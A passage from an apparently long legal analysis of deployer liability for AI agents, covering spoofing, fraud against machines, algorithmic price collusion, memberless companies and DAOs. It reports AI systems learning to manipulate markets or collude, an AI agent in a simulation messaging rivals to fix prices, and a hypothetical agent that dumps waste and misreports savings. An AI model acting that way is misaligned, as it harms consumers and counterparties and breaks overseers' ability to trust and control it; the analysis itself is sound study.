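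Investigators can also look at how the firm trained the agent. People chose the reward, the permitted actions and any penalty for suspicious patterns, and there are usually records of those choices. If engineers removed a spoofing penalty because it reduced profits, that would be nearly as revealing as Park's "decoy". What the firm learns later also counts. Once a compliance officer has reported that an agent cancels nearly all its large orders, a manager who leaves it running can hardly say that nobody expected it to cancel the next ones.

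The hardest case is a firm that tested its agent carefully, found no spoofing, and then profited when the agent later learned to spoof. The traders on the other side have little recourse under American law. The firm deserves less blame than Coscia, but it has still kept money it would probably have had to give up if an employee had earned it the same way.

Fletcher's proposal would cover this firm, but it could also cover Knight, which badly distorted prices but mainly harmed itself. Large honest orders also move prices. A rule based on harm therefore needs a way to distinguish false signals from real ones.

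### The European Union's partly effect-based rule

Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which has applied since 2016, first defines manipulation by an order's effects. Placing an order is manipulation if it gives, "or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price, or holds the price at an artificial level. The person who placed it has a defence if they establish both that they had legitimate reasons and that the conduct was an accepted market practice. The article also covers placing and cancelling orders through "algorithmic and high-frequency trading strategies".

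Under this rule, the firm with the learning program in the corn example faces liability. Its 300 offers made supply look four times as large as it was, the price fell, and the firm has no legitimate reason to give. Nobody has to prove what its staff intended. In 2010, in a case about the broker Winterflood, the English Court of Appeal interpreted an earlier British market abuse law similarly, holding that the regulator did not have to show a purpose of misleading the market.

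Intention still matters in some cases. The grain dealer's offers were not a false signal because the dealer really wanted to sell, so a regulator needs some knowledge of the dealer's wishes to tell the two cases apart. A learning program has no wishes that a witness could describe, but regulators can ask whether its large orders ever had a realistic chance of being filled. A fill rate like the 0.08% for Coscia's large orders would show that they did not. Other parts of Article 12, including the one on spreading false information, apply only if the person knew or ought to have known that the information was false.

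The penalties also depend on intent. National regulators must be able to fine companies at least €15 million or 15% of their annual turnover for manipulation, whether or not it was intentional. A companion directive requires criminal penalties only for serious, intentional cases. Unintended manipulation can therefore lead to a large fine for the company without anyone going to prison, which seems a reasonable division.

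EU law also gives the duty to supervise more force. Firms that trade by algorithm must have controls that prevent anyone from using their systems in ways that breach the Market Abuse Regulation. Because that regulation covers unintended spoofing, the controls must cover it too. An American broker could argue that its controls don't have to.

### Has it happened in a real market?

No regulator or prosecutor appears to have publicly accused a firm of manipulating a market through a system that learned to do it, whether or not the firm intended it. The programs in the Coscia, Athena, Thakkar and Knight cases all followed instructions that people had written. For learning systems, the claim that deployers exploit intent rules therefore still rests on scholars' explanations of how they could.

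The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. Public market data do not identify who placed each order, so outside researchers cannot reconstruct one trader's sequence of actions, which they would need to detect spoofing. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, notes that measures of herding and coordinated trading exist but that no study it reviewed applies them to live trading by such agents. Exchanges and regulators can see who placed each order, but they would still need to learn how the program came to act as it did, and a firm that settles a spoofing charge has little reason to volunteer that.

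Regulators describe unintended manipulation by algorithms as a danger, but do not claim to have caught a case. In 2021 the OECD raised the possibility that algorithms could learn to manipulate markets, and the Dutch markets regulator did the same in 2023. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. In the United States, CFTC staff issued an advisory in December 2024 reminding firms that their existing duties apply when they use AI. The staff did not explain whose intention counts when a program has taught itself to spoof.

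## Do fraud and price-fixing laws apply when machines deal with machines?

Spoofing law requires the trader to have a guilty mind. Fraud law has often required the victim to have a mind too, because deceiving someone meant making them believe something false, and a vending machine has no beliefs. Price-fixing law forbids competitors to agree on prices, which takes at least two minds. When programs buy from, lend to and compete with other programs, the fraud or price-fixing requirement may not be met.

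### Can anyone deceive a machine?

In 1903 an English judge defined deceit as inducing "a man to believe that a thing is true which is false". When people cheated machines, the courts usually fell back on theft. In 1887 they upheld a larceny conviction for putting a brass disc into a cigarette machine. But nobody can steal a service, such as a car wash, and as late as 2004 the High Court accepted the prevailing opinion that nobody could deceive a machine in law. So a lie that was a crime when told to a bank clerk might not be the same crime when typed into the bank's website. This was a gap under the employee test, but it hurt deployers, because a company that replaced its clerk with software lost some of the protection that the clerk had given it.

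Section 2 of the UK's *Fraud Act 2006* extended fraud to cover false statements made to machines. A person commits the offence by dishonestly making a false representation in order to gain something or cause a loss, so nobody has to believe it. Subsection 5 adds that a representation may count as made if someone submits it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The Law Commission had thought this addition unnecessary, but the government included it, reasoning that it would be artificial to treat a false statement differently because only software received it.

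The Act removes the need for a human mind only on the receiving side. Whoever makes the representation must still know that it is, or might be, untrue or misleading. If one company's AI agent invents a false statement and sends it to another company's agent, the sending agent's lack of a mind still matters, even though the receiving agent's no longer does.

American federal law has no equivalent of subsection 5. Wire fraud, the usual charge for online schemes, requires a material misrepresentation. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that a misrepresentation is material if it can influence the decision of whoever it addresses, and American courts have not required the decision-maker to be human. Michael Coscia's decoy orders misled other firms' trading programs, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. Two cryptocurrency prosecutions have tested how much further fraud law reaches.

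### The Mango Markets loans

Mango Markets was a trading and lending service that ran as code on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Customers deposited assets as collateral. The code valued the collateral at market prices and let customers borrow against it without a loan officer's approval.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg used two accounts to trade with himself in contracts tied to MNGO, Mango's own token. He then bought MNGO on the outside exchanges from which Mango took its prices, and the price rose more than tenfold within an hour. Mango's code counted his paper profit as collateral, which let him borrow about $110 million of other customers' deposits. He later returned about $67 million under a deal with the token's holders. Eisenberg publicly called his trades "legal open market actions, using the protocol as designed".

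A jury convicted Avraham Eisenberg in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the two commodities convictions, because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that Mango made borrowers promise to repay. Mango had no terms of service, "just the word 'borrow'". Eisenberg also hadn't lied about his collateral, since the platform measured its value automatically.

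Automation mattered to the ruling because it removed a likely source of evidence. A human lender would normally have made Eisenberg sign a form promising repayment and describing his collateral, and any lie on the form would have been evidence of fraud. Mango had replaced the form with a button. The judge did not hold that software cannot be a victim, and a deployer can mostly avoid this gap in the evidence by writing terms of service. The ruling is therefore narrower than "code is law", the theory that anything a program permits is allowed.

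The defence also covers only what Eisenberg did on Mango. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged his alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms by its effect on the wider market, not by how Mango worked.

Prosecutors appealed the wire fraud acquittal and filed their brief in December 2025. They argue that "borrow" ordinarily implies repayment, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they repaid. They also say the algorithm was ordinary code, like the programs banks use to approve loans, and that humans could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades. The appeals court does not seem to have ruled yet.

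### Eight bait transactions

The victims in the second case were themselves running aggressive trading bots. Anyone can see pending orders on the Ethereum blockchain. A "sandwich" bot looks for somebody else's large purchase, buys the same token first, and sells once the large purchase has pushed up the price.

Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, set a trap for these bots in April 2023. They ran more than a dozen validators, the computers that take turns adding blocks of transactions to the ledger. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, and court reporting by DL News' *Court dispatch*, the scheme had four steps:

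1. When one of their validators was due to add a block, the brothers announced eight purchases of thinly traded tokens as bait.
2. The bots spent about $25 million on those tokens, expecting to resell them at a profit once the brothers' purchases went through. In one trade that prosecutors presented, a bot paid $2.3 million for $8.25 worth of Shiba Inu tokens.
3. A widely used program called MEV-Boost keeps a block's contents secret until the validator commits to the block by signing its header, a summary of the contents. The brothers signed a header with two important fields set to zero. The relay, the software that passes blocks to validators, did not check those fields and revealed the contents.
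4. The brothers rebuilt the block, replacing their purchases with sales. The bots had now bought the brothers' nearly worthless tokens and could not resell them.

The government charged the brothers with wire fraud and related conspiracies. The jury deadlocked in November 2025 after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025).

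The brothers then asked Judge Jessica Clarke to acquit them, and the two sides disagreed about what counts as a lie on a blockchain. The prosecutor called both the bait and the invalid signature deception. The bots' owners had testified that they would not have let the bots trade if they had known what would follow. According to MEV-Boost's specifications, the software was meant to stop validators from changing blocks, and its developers fixed the bug within 24 hours. James's lawyer replied that the bait orders contained no promise about their place in the block, and that the software had no terms of service. When Clarke asked whether Ethereum's automatic penalty for an invalid signature worked like a rule, the lawyer called it merely a "disincentive".

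Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026. She found that the false fields could not be material because the relay never read them, so they had "no effect on the behavior" of the recipient. She described Ethereum as "trustless" and "highly adversarial". The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes her as saying that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She said she was not deciding whether the conduct was moral or broke laws that prosecutors had not used.

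The ruling on the header would probably be the same if a human clerk had run the relay and released the contents without reading the form, because a lie can't influence anyone if nobody reads it. Prosecutors would have had an easier case in England, where section 2 does not require the lie to have any effect, but they would still have had to prove dishonesty and show that two zeros amounted to an untrue statement.

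The government cannot appeal this acquittal because the jury never reached a verdict that an appeals court could restore. Eisenberg's jury reached such a verdict, so his case is the one that could set a precedent.

The defendants in both cases were humans who had planned every step, and nobody doubted that they acted deliberately, so neither case shows a deployer using its agent to avoid liability. The deployers lost money because the defendants better understood the rules that the bots and lending code followed. The prosecution in the second case also had few sympathetic victims. *Judge Acquits Crypto Trading Brothers of Alleged Theft of $25 Million* (Pearl, 2026) notes that only one person from the three entities behind the bots came forward as an alleged victim.

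### A ticket limit written for humans

Ticket sales show the opposite problem, in which software gets around a rule designed for human buyers. A limit of six tickets per customer works well when people buy by hand, but a program can open thousands of accounts and buy six with each.

Congress responded with the Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016. It bans getting around any security measure or control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted limits. It also bans reselling tickets that the reseller knew, or should have known, were obtained that way. The Act therefore gives the seller's limits legal force, and prosecutors don't have to show that anyone deceived the seller's website.

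In August 2025 the Federal Trade Commission sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, under the act. It alleged that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets from Ticketmaster in 14 months for nearly $57 million and resold some of them for about $64 million. The company allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert in Las Vegas, which had a six-ticket limit. The commission said the company used fictitious accounts, disguised its internet addresses and ran devices that received verification codes for many phone numbers at once.

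Key Investment Group had sued the commission first, arguing that a law against bots did not apply because the company used none. This reversed the usual defence, since the company was claiming that humans had done the buying. Despite the act's name, its prohibition does not mention bots. It covers anyone who circumvents the limit, whether by hand or by program.

### Why price-fixing needs an agreement

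Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has described the agreement prosecutors must prove as "a meeting of minds". Two petrol stations across the road from each other can charge high prices for years without breaking this law. Each owner can read the other's sign and knows that the other will match any cut within minutes, so neither cuts. If the owners agree to keep prices high, they commit a crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

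Drivers pay the same in both cases, but the law tolerates silent coordination, mainly because a judge could make no sensible order against it. A seller cannot forget what a rival charges, and a court that told it to ignore that price would have to set the right price itself. Tolerating silent coordination also seemed to do little harm, because people thought it worked only in markets with very few sellers. Larger groups had to talk to settle on a price and punish anyone who undercut it, and talking left evidence.

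Price-fixing law applies without difficulty to software that only carries out a human agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors. They had agreed on the prices and then used pricing algorithms to apply them. The law is harder to apply when the programs themselves do the coordinating.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known demonstration. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each chose one of 15 prices in every period. Each firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Its program kept a table estimating the long-run profit from each price, given the prices both firms had charged in the previous period. The programs began by choosing prices almost at random and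 gradually shifted to whichever had the highest estimated profit. They could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

The researchers measured the result with a profit gain:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain is 0 under ordinary competition and 1 under a perfect cartel. The programs typically reached between 0.7 and 0.9. In the basic version of this market, a perfect cartel earns each firm about 50% more than competition does, so a gain of 0.8 means about 40% more profit. The gain fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, still far above the competitive level.

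To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other. The other cut its price in response, and both prices then returned to their old level within several periods. The programs had learned to punish a price cut, which is how a cartel deters its members from undercutting one another.

The main weakness is that the programs in the basic experiment needed about 850,000 periods on average to settle, which is almost a century for a shop that changes its prices every hour. Real firms could train their programs in simulation first, but the programs would then face rivals they had not trained with. The result also depends on how the programs learn. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) found that programs ended up much closer to competitive prices when they also worked out what they would have earned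 at the prices they did not choose.

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) extends the question to financial markets. Its Q-learning traders all had private information about an asset's true value. Trading heavily on that information moves the price and reveals it to the market, so the traders earn more as a group if each holds back. They learned to hold back "without agreement, communication, or intent", and the reason depended on how much random trading there was. When there was little, they could tell from the price that somebody had traded too much, and responded by trading aggressively themselves. When there was a lot, an aggressive trade sometimes lost money by bad luck, and the program stopped trying it. All the programs made this mistake and became too cautious, which the researchers call artificial stupidity.

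A court that wanted to catch learned collusion might treat punishment of price cuts as a sign of an understanding between the programs. On this second route, the programs did not punish price cuts, but they harmed the market in much the same way.

Language models need much less time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two pricing agents based on GPT-4 in a market like Calvano's for 300 periods and told them to seek long-run profit. Prices rose well above the competitive level. When the instructions also reminded the agents that lower prices sell more, they charged less, but still more than the competitive price. The agents' written plans included avoiding price wars. Neither set of instructions mentioned collusion, so a deployer could give either one in good faith.

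There is less evidence from real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and colleagues, 2024) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose if both did, by 28% in an early version of the paper. The researchers inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in how they set prices. They could not see the software, so they can't say whether it learned to collude or whether the stations bought the same software.

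Two human managers who kept prices high merely by watching each other would break no law, so this silent convergence is not a gap under the employee test. But the rule rests on the belief that sellers can rarely keep prices high without talking, and that belief has weakened.

Programs can also agree on prices by exchanging messages. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business against other AI agents, had written to its three rivals and persuaded them to charge common prices. It had been instructed to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Human sales managers who exchanged those messages would clearly have committed a crime. If an exchange between programs can bind a company to a purchase, it should also be able to count as a price-fixing agreement, so a civil court would probably find a conspiracy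 between the companies. A criminal conviction would be harder because it also requires intent, and no human here intended to fix prices. No court seems to have faced this gap yet.

### Landlords, hotels and a shared tool

The companies that regulators have pursued bought pricing software from the same supplier, so a case against them depends on the supplier's role. Each customer's contract is with the supplier, and plaintiffs must connect the competitors to each other. One way is to show that each company joined the scheme knowing that its rivals were joining and that it would work only if they did.

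RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states accused it of collecting confidential rent and lease data from competing landlords and using the data to recommend prices to all of them. They said RealPage controlled about 80% of the market for such software. The complaint quoted a RealPage executive as saying that "there is greater good in everybody succeeding" than in competing in a way that keeps the whole industry down. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

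In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that included no fine and no admission of wrongdoing. Under its terms, RealPage's software may no longer use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent, and may train on such data only if it is at least a year old. In a separate suit by tenants, Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, and more than twenty other companies agreed to pay over $141 million in total, including $50 million from Greystar.

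Hotel guests in Las Vegas lost a similar-looking case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, over pricing software that several hotels on the Strip had licensed from Cendyn. A trial judge dismissed the suit in 2024 because the hotels had adopted the software at different times over about ten years, they did not have to follow its recommendations, and the guests had not plausibly alleged that it pooled the hotels' confidential data. On appeal the guests argued only that the licences, taken together, restrained trade. The Ninth Circuit rejected this in August 2025, reasoning that buying the same software as a rival does not limit anyone's freedom to set prices.

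The cases differ mostly in what data the customers shared. RealPage's customers gave it information that they would not have given each other, and received advice based on everyone's information. Cendyn's customers, as far as the court could tell, used the same software without sharing data through it. Courts still disagree about how severely to judge arrangements like RealPage's. A federal judge in Tennessee decided in 2023 that tenants must prove that RealPage's software harmed competition in their markets. A judge in Seattle decided in 2024, in a case against RealPage's competitor Yardi, that such a scheme could be illegal in itself, like an ordinary cartel.

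The RealPage executive's quotation is fairly good evidence that the company wanted its customers to compete less. It doesn't show that anyone chose software because software cannot agree to anything, since landlords would also have valued a tool that saved staff time. But the arrangement did help landlords in court, because they could say they had never discussed rents with each other.

### New laws on shared pricing tools

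New York was the first state to ban rent-setting software of this kind, in a law that took effect in December 2025. If a landlord knowingly or recklessly follows recommendations from a program that pools rental data from several landlords, the law treats this as an agreement not to compete, so tenants' lawyers no longer have to prove a meeting of minds. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that its recommendations are protected speech. The lawsuit is conduct on the fourth rung of the ladder of evidence, although a company would also have commercial reasons to fight a law that bans its product.

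California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price. The law bans using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and bans pressuring others to adopt its prices. It also makes lawsuits easier to begin, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that rule out independent action by the companies. A Connecticut ban on rent-setting tools that use competitors' non-public data took effect the same month.

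All three laws apply only when competitors share a tool. If two landlords each trained their own program on public listings, and the programs learned to keep rents high by reacting to each other, there would be no shared tool to ban and no agreement to prove.

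## Can a deployer leave no legal person behind its agent?

A tenant whose landlord escapes price-fixing law at least knows whom to sue. A deployer could go further and try to remove itself, so that a victim finds only software or an empty company.

Company law already allows much of this. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, so it makes its own contracts and owes its own debts. Its owners usually have limited liability, so if the company cannot pay, they lose what they invested but not their other property. But they are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves, and courts sometimes "pierce the veil" and make them pay the company's debts if they used it for fraud or treated its money as their own.

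In 1966 New York's highest court considered the case of a taxi owner who had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. It held that this alone did not make him personally liable to a pedestrian injured by one of the cabs. The pedestrian could still sue the driver. If software had been driving, he would have been left with a claim against a company that had two taxis and a $10,000 insurance policy.

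### A company with no members

The owners of an American limited liability company (LLC) are called members, and a private contract called the operating agreement sets its rules. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that an LLC could exist with no members at all and do whatever a program decided. Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, later set out the method in four steps:

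1. A founder creates an ordinary LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The LLC adopts an operating agreement that commits it to act as a particular program determines.
3. The founder transfers the program and its hardware to the LLC.
4. The founder leaves.

The LLC can still own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, but no human governs it from within. The method works only if the LLC can continue without members. A model statute that more than twenty states have based their LLC laws on dissolves a company after 90 consecutive days without members, which allows time to replace a member who has died. But the 90-day rule is not on the statute's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change. New York's law is more explicit, as Bayern (2019) points out in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, because it allows 180 days "or such other period" as the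 agreement provides.

In a series of replies to Bayern, the lawyer Matthew Scherer objects that New York defines an LLC as an organization "of one or more persons", so a company without members stops being an LLC. He also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern answers that a general definition cannot override a section that expressly lets a company continue without members, and that some states let people register a company before it has any members. He also asks who would bring the case, arguing that if a robot's company bought a house and the neighbours found out eight months later, cancelling the sale would help nobody.

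Bayern's reading of the text is more convincing. But the house is a convenient example, because everyone involved got what they bargained for. A judge faced with an unpaid victim would have more reason to look for a human behind the company.

Bayern also proposes fallbacks that avoid the dispute about members. The founder can create two LLCs, make each the only member of the other and then leave both. Or the founder can pay 1,000 strangers to become members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 of them to promise to vote no. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts Bayern's reading of the statutes but accepts that the paired companies would work.

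LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, thinks criminals would gain most from such companies. A program cannot go to prison and does not fear capture, and an anonymous LLC could hide what controls it. One of his examples is a program that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of companies. He doubts any one government could stop this, because a company can register wherever the rules are loosest and do business elsewhere. Governments also earn money from registrations, which supplied 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their real owners to the government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States.

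An ordinary business has less to gain. Bayern noted in 2014 that an LLC does not protect a designer from liability for their own carelessness, so a selfish developer "may have little reason" to set one up. A founder who leaves also gives up control and any right to the profits. LoPucki observes that the program could send its surplus money to the founder, but those payments would help a court identify the founder as the real owner. A deployer who wants profits with limited risk can own an LLC in the usual way.

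No court appears to have ruled on a memberless company run by software, and there is no well-documented example of one in operation. Secret ones could exist, since operating agreements are private. The closest publicised case is Manfred, an AI agent that obtained a tax number for its own company and opened a bank account in the company's name, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Manfred Has an EIN* (2026). Its developer, Justice Conder, calls the result a "zero-human company". BlockEden.xyz is a blockchain business, and Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* attributes the claim to the developers. Even if Manfred completed the forms, the company could still have a human owner. The US tax agency requires applicants for a company tax number to name a human "responsible party", so there was probably a person behind Manfred.

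### The exchange that belonged to its community

Some deployers have instead said that no particular person owns their software. The best-known attempt began with bZeroX, a company founded by Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner. Its bZx Protocol was a set of programs on the Ethereum blockchain that let customers bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. American law generally allows retail customers to make such trades only on registered exchanges, and bZeroX had not registered. The company also held administrator keys that let it change the programs or suspend trading.

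In August 2021 bZeroX transferred the keys to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), an online group whose members vote with digital tokens. The group later took the name Ooki DAO. The programs and the business stayed the same.

Kistner had said on a public call that the founders would take every possible step to make sure that when regulators asked them to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community". Companies seldom say such things in public. This meets the standard of the fifth rung on the ladder of evidence, because a founder stated that the new structure was meant to make compliance impossible.

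The plan failed. In September 2022 the derivatives regulator, the CFTC, settled with bZeroX, Bean and Kistner for $250,000. The agency said in its order that the founders had hoped to make the DAO "enforcement-proof". It sued Ooki DAO itself in a federal court in California the same day.

The CFTC first had to deliver the lawsuit to a defendant with no office or directors. It sent the papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. Several cryptocurrency groups objected that a DAO was a technology, not an organisation that anyone could sue. Judge William Orrick told the CFTC to also serve at least one identifiable token holder, so it served Bean and Kistner. He then held that the DAO had received proper notice and that it was an unincorporated association, an old legal category for groups that act together without forming a company.

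Ooki DAO never appeared in court, and in June 2023 Judge Orrick entered a default judgment against it. He held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act, imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned it from trading and ordered its website offline. The decision is a weaker precedent than a contested one because nobody argued the DAO's side. A penalty is also hard to collect from a group whose members are mostly anonymous.

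The founders may also have made things worse for the DAO's members. They had not registered the DAO as a company, which would have given its members limited liability. After a hacker stole about $55 million from the protocol in 2021, some customers sued. In March 2023 a federal judge in San Diego let them argue that the token holders were partners in a general partnership, whose members are each personally liable for its debts.

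Ooki's programs followed fixed instructions, so the case does not show what would happen with an agent that makes its own choices. But the regulator won without having to decide what the software was. People could vote to change the code, and the court treated those people as the organisation.

### Code that nobody can change

Tornado Cash came closer to having nobody in control. It is a "mixer", a tool on Ethereum that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a standard amount into a shared pool, receives a secret code, and later uses the code to withdraw the same amount to a different account. The public ledger shows both transactions, but it is hard to tell that they are connected. In 2020 its developers permanently gave up the power to alter or stop the main programs.

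In August 2022 the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. Six users sued, with funding from the exchange Coinbase.

The law behind the sanctions lets the government block "property" in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the unchangeable programs were not property, because nobody can own something that nobody can control or keep others from using. The court acknowledged the danger of leaving the mixer open to criminals but said Congress would have to update the law. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

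So the government lost here because there was no owner. A bank that laundered money for North Korea could not have made this argument, which points to a gap under the employee test. But the developers had another plausible reason to lock the code, since users of a mixer don't want to trust an operator who could take their money or reveal their identities. The case is therefore much weaker evidence of purpose than Kistner's words.

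The ruling also protected only the programs, not their makers. Prosecutors had charged Roman Storm, one of the three founders, in 2023, focusing on what the founders still ran and earned from, including the website most people used to reach the mixer. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions, and Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction. A Dutch court had already sentenced another founder, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months for money laundering in May 2024, rejecting the argument that the software ran by itself. He appealed.

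### Something for a victim to sue

North Dakota, Idaho and Utah deny AI legal personality by statute. Idaho's law also covers animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", so it is apparently also meant to block campaigns to give rivers legal rights. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines the Idaho and Utah laws and agrees that today's AI does not qualify, but supports reconsidering if AI develops morally relevant interests or if recognising it would serve society.

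These laws would help a court reject the "separate legal entity" argument that a Canadian tribunal attributed to Air Canada. They do little about Bayern's method, in which an LLC is the legal person and software makes its decisions. They also don't identify who should pay when software causes harm, and neither do statutes that name software as the driver.

Some scholars would therefore grant AI a limited form of legal personality for the victims' benefit. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine a program that earns enough to pay for its own servers and harms someone years after its owner's death. They compare it to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a court arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize the program's money or "arrest" its software without deciding whether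 the program is conscious.

Ships are a good precedent, but a ship has value and can be in only one harbour at a time, whereas a program can be copied and its account may be empty.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, propose an "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans must own. It could act only with a secure digital certificate, so anyone harmed could trace the act to the company and its owners. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also expect the AI systems to obey the law, because damages would drain the money and computing power the systems need for their goals. Traceability is the more convincing benefit, since it requires only a register and a certificate. Deterrence depends on the systems planning ahead and caring about the company's survival. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, doubt that corporate-style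 legal personality would be a lasting solution for more advanced AI.

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, may test a similar idea. According to Government Technology, Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, once told the state's AI commission that software probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in state policy. *Delaware Secretary of State partners with Norm Ai to propose the AIC* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, July 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage. It could own property and be sued in its own name. Its one member, a person or a company, would owe its debts only if they gave it too little capital or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of the law. The company would have to keep a log of its activities and tell everyone it dealt with that it was a test. Officials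 could suspend it, and the programme would end after 30 months.

These rules are in some ways stricter than those for an ordinary LLC, which has no comparable duties to log its activities or warn its customers. But the main attraction is the member's protection from liability. A lawyer quoted by Spotlight Delaware said the incentive to join was the chance to test an autonomous entity "with a liability shield". Whether a victim would be paid depends mostly on how much capital Delaware requires and whether it also requires insurance.

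Nay's company, Norm Ai, sells compliance software and leads the partnership developing the framework. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* criticises the proposal because it was written by the official who would run the scheme and the founder whose firm is helping design it. In October 2026 James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

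The draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would need a three-fifths majority in each house. Nobody had introduced it by mid-November, when *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported that the state's freedom of information law would not cover many of the records companies submit to regulators under the bill. The public might then learn little about the harm these companies caused or whether they paid for it.

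## Can a deployer avoid guilt by not knowing what its agent will do?

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind, so a company can avoid conviction if nobody inside it had one. A deployer whose staff know little about what their agent does may therefore be harder to convict than one whose staff watch it closely.

### Four states of mind and one factory

The Model Penal Code, a 1962 draft that many American states have borrowed from, ranks guilty states of mind. People act purposely if they want the result, and knowingly if they are practically certain of it. They act recklessly if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and take it anyway. They act negligently if they miss a risk they should have noticed. Both recklessness and negligence must involve a gross departure from normal conduct, so an ordinary slip is not a crime. If an offence names no state of mind, the code requires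 at least recklessness.

Suppose a factory has a permit to release a limited amount of treated wastewater into a river, and an AI agent runs the pumps. One night the agent saves money by releasing untreated waste. Under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, a knowing violation is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, while a negligent one is a misdemeanour punishable by up to one year.

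If the manager told the agent to dump the waste, the agent's autonomy doesn't protect the manager. Federal law punishes a person who wilfully causes a crime as if they had committed it themselves, and the instruction is written evidence against the manager.

Suppose the manager only told the agent to cut treatment costs by 40%. That instruction is lawful on its face, so the manager's guilt depends on what they knew. Engineers may have explained that no lawful method could save more than 15%. If the agent then reported savings of 40%, a manager who understood what that meant and left it running would knowingly be breaking the law. If the engineers had only warned that the agent might cheat, setting the target was probably reckless, but recklessness falls short of knowledge, so prosecutors could pursue only the misdemeanour.

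If the manager told the agent to run the plant as well as it could, the instruction did not encourage dumping. A manager who had tested the agent and installed alarms has probably committed no crime, but one who gave it control of the valves without any alarm may have been negligent.

Vaguer instructions therefore tend to lead to a lesser charge, mainly because they leave less evidence of what the manager expected. But a manager who says "do your best" after seeing the agent dump waste in tests is guiltier than one who sets a hard target in good faith.

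### Refusing to look

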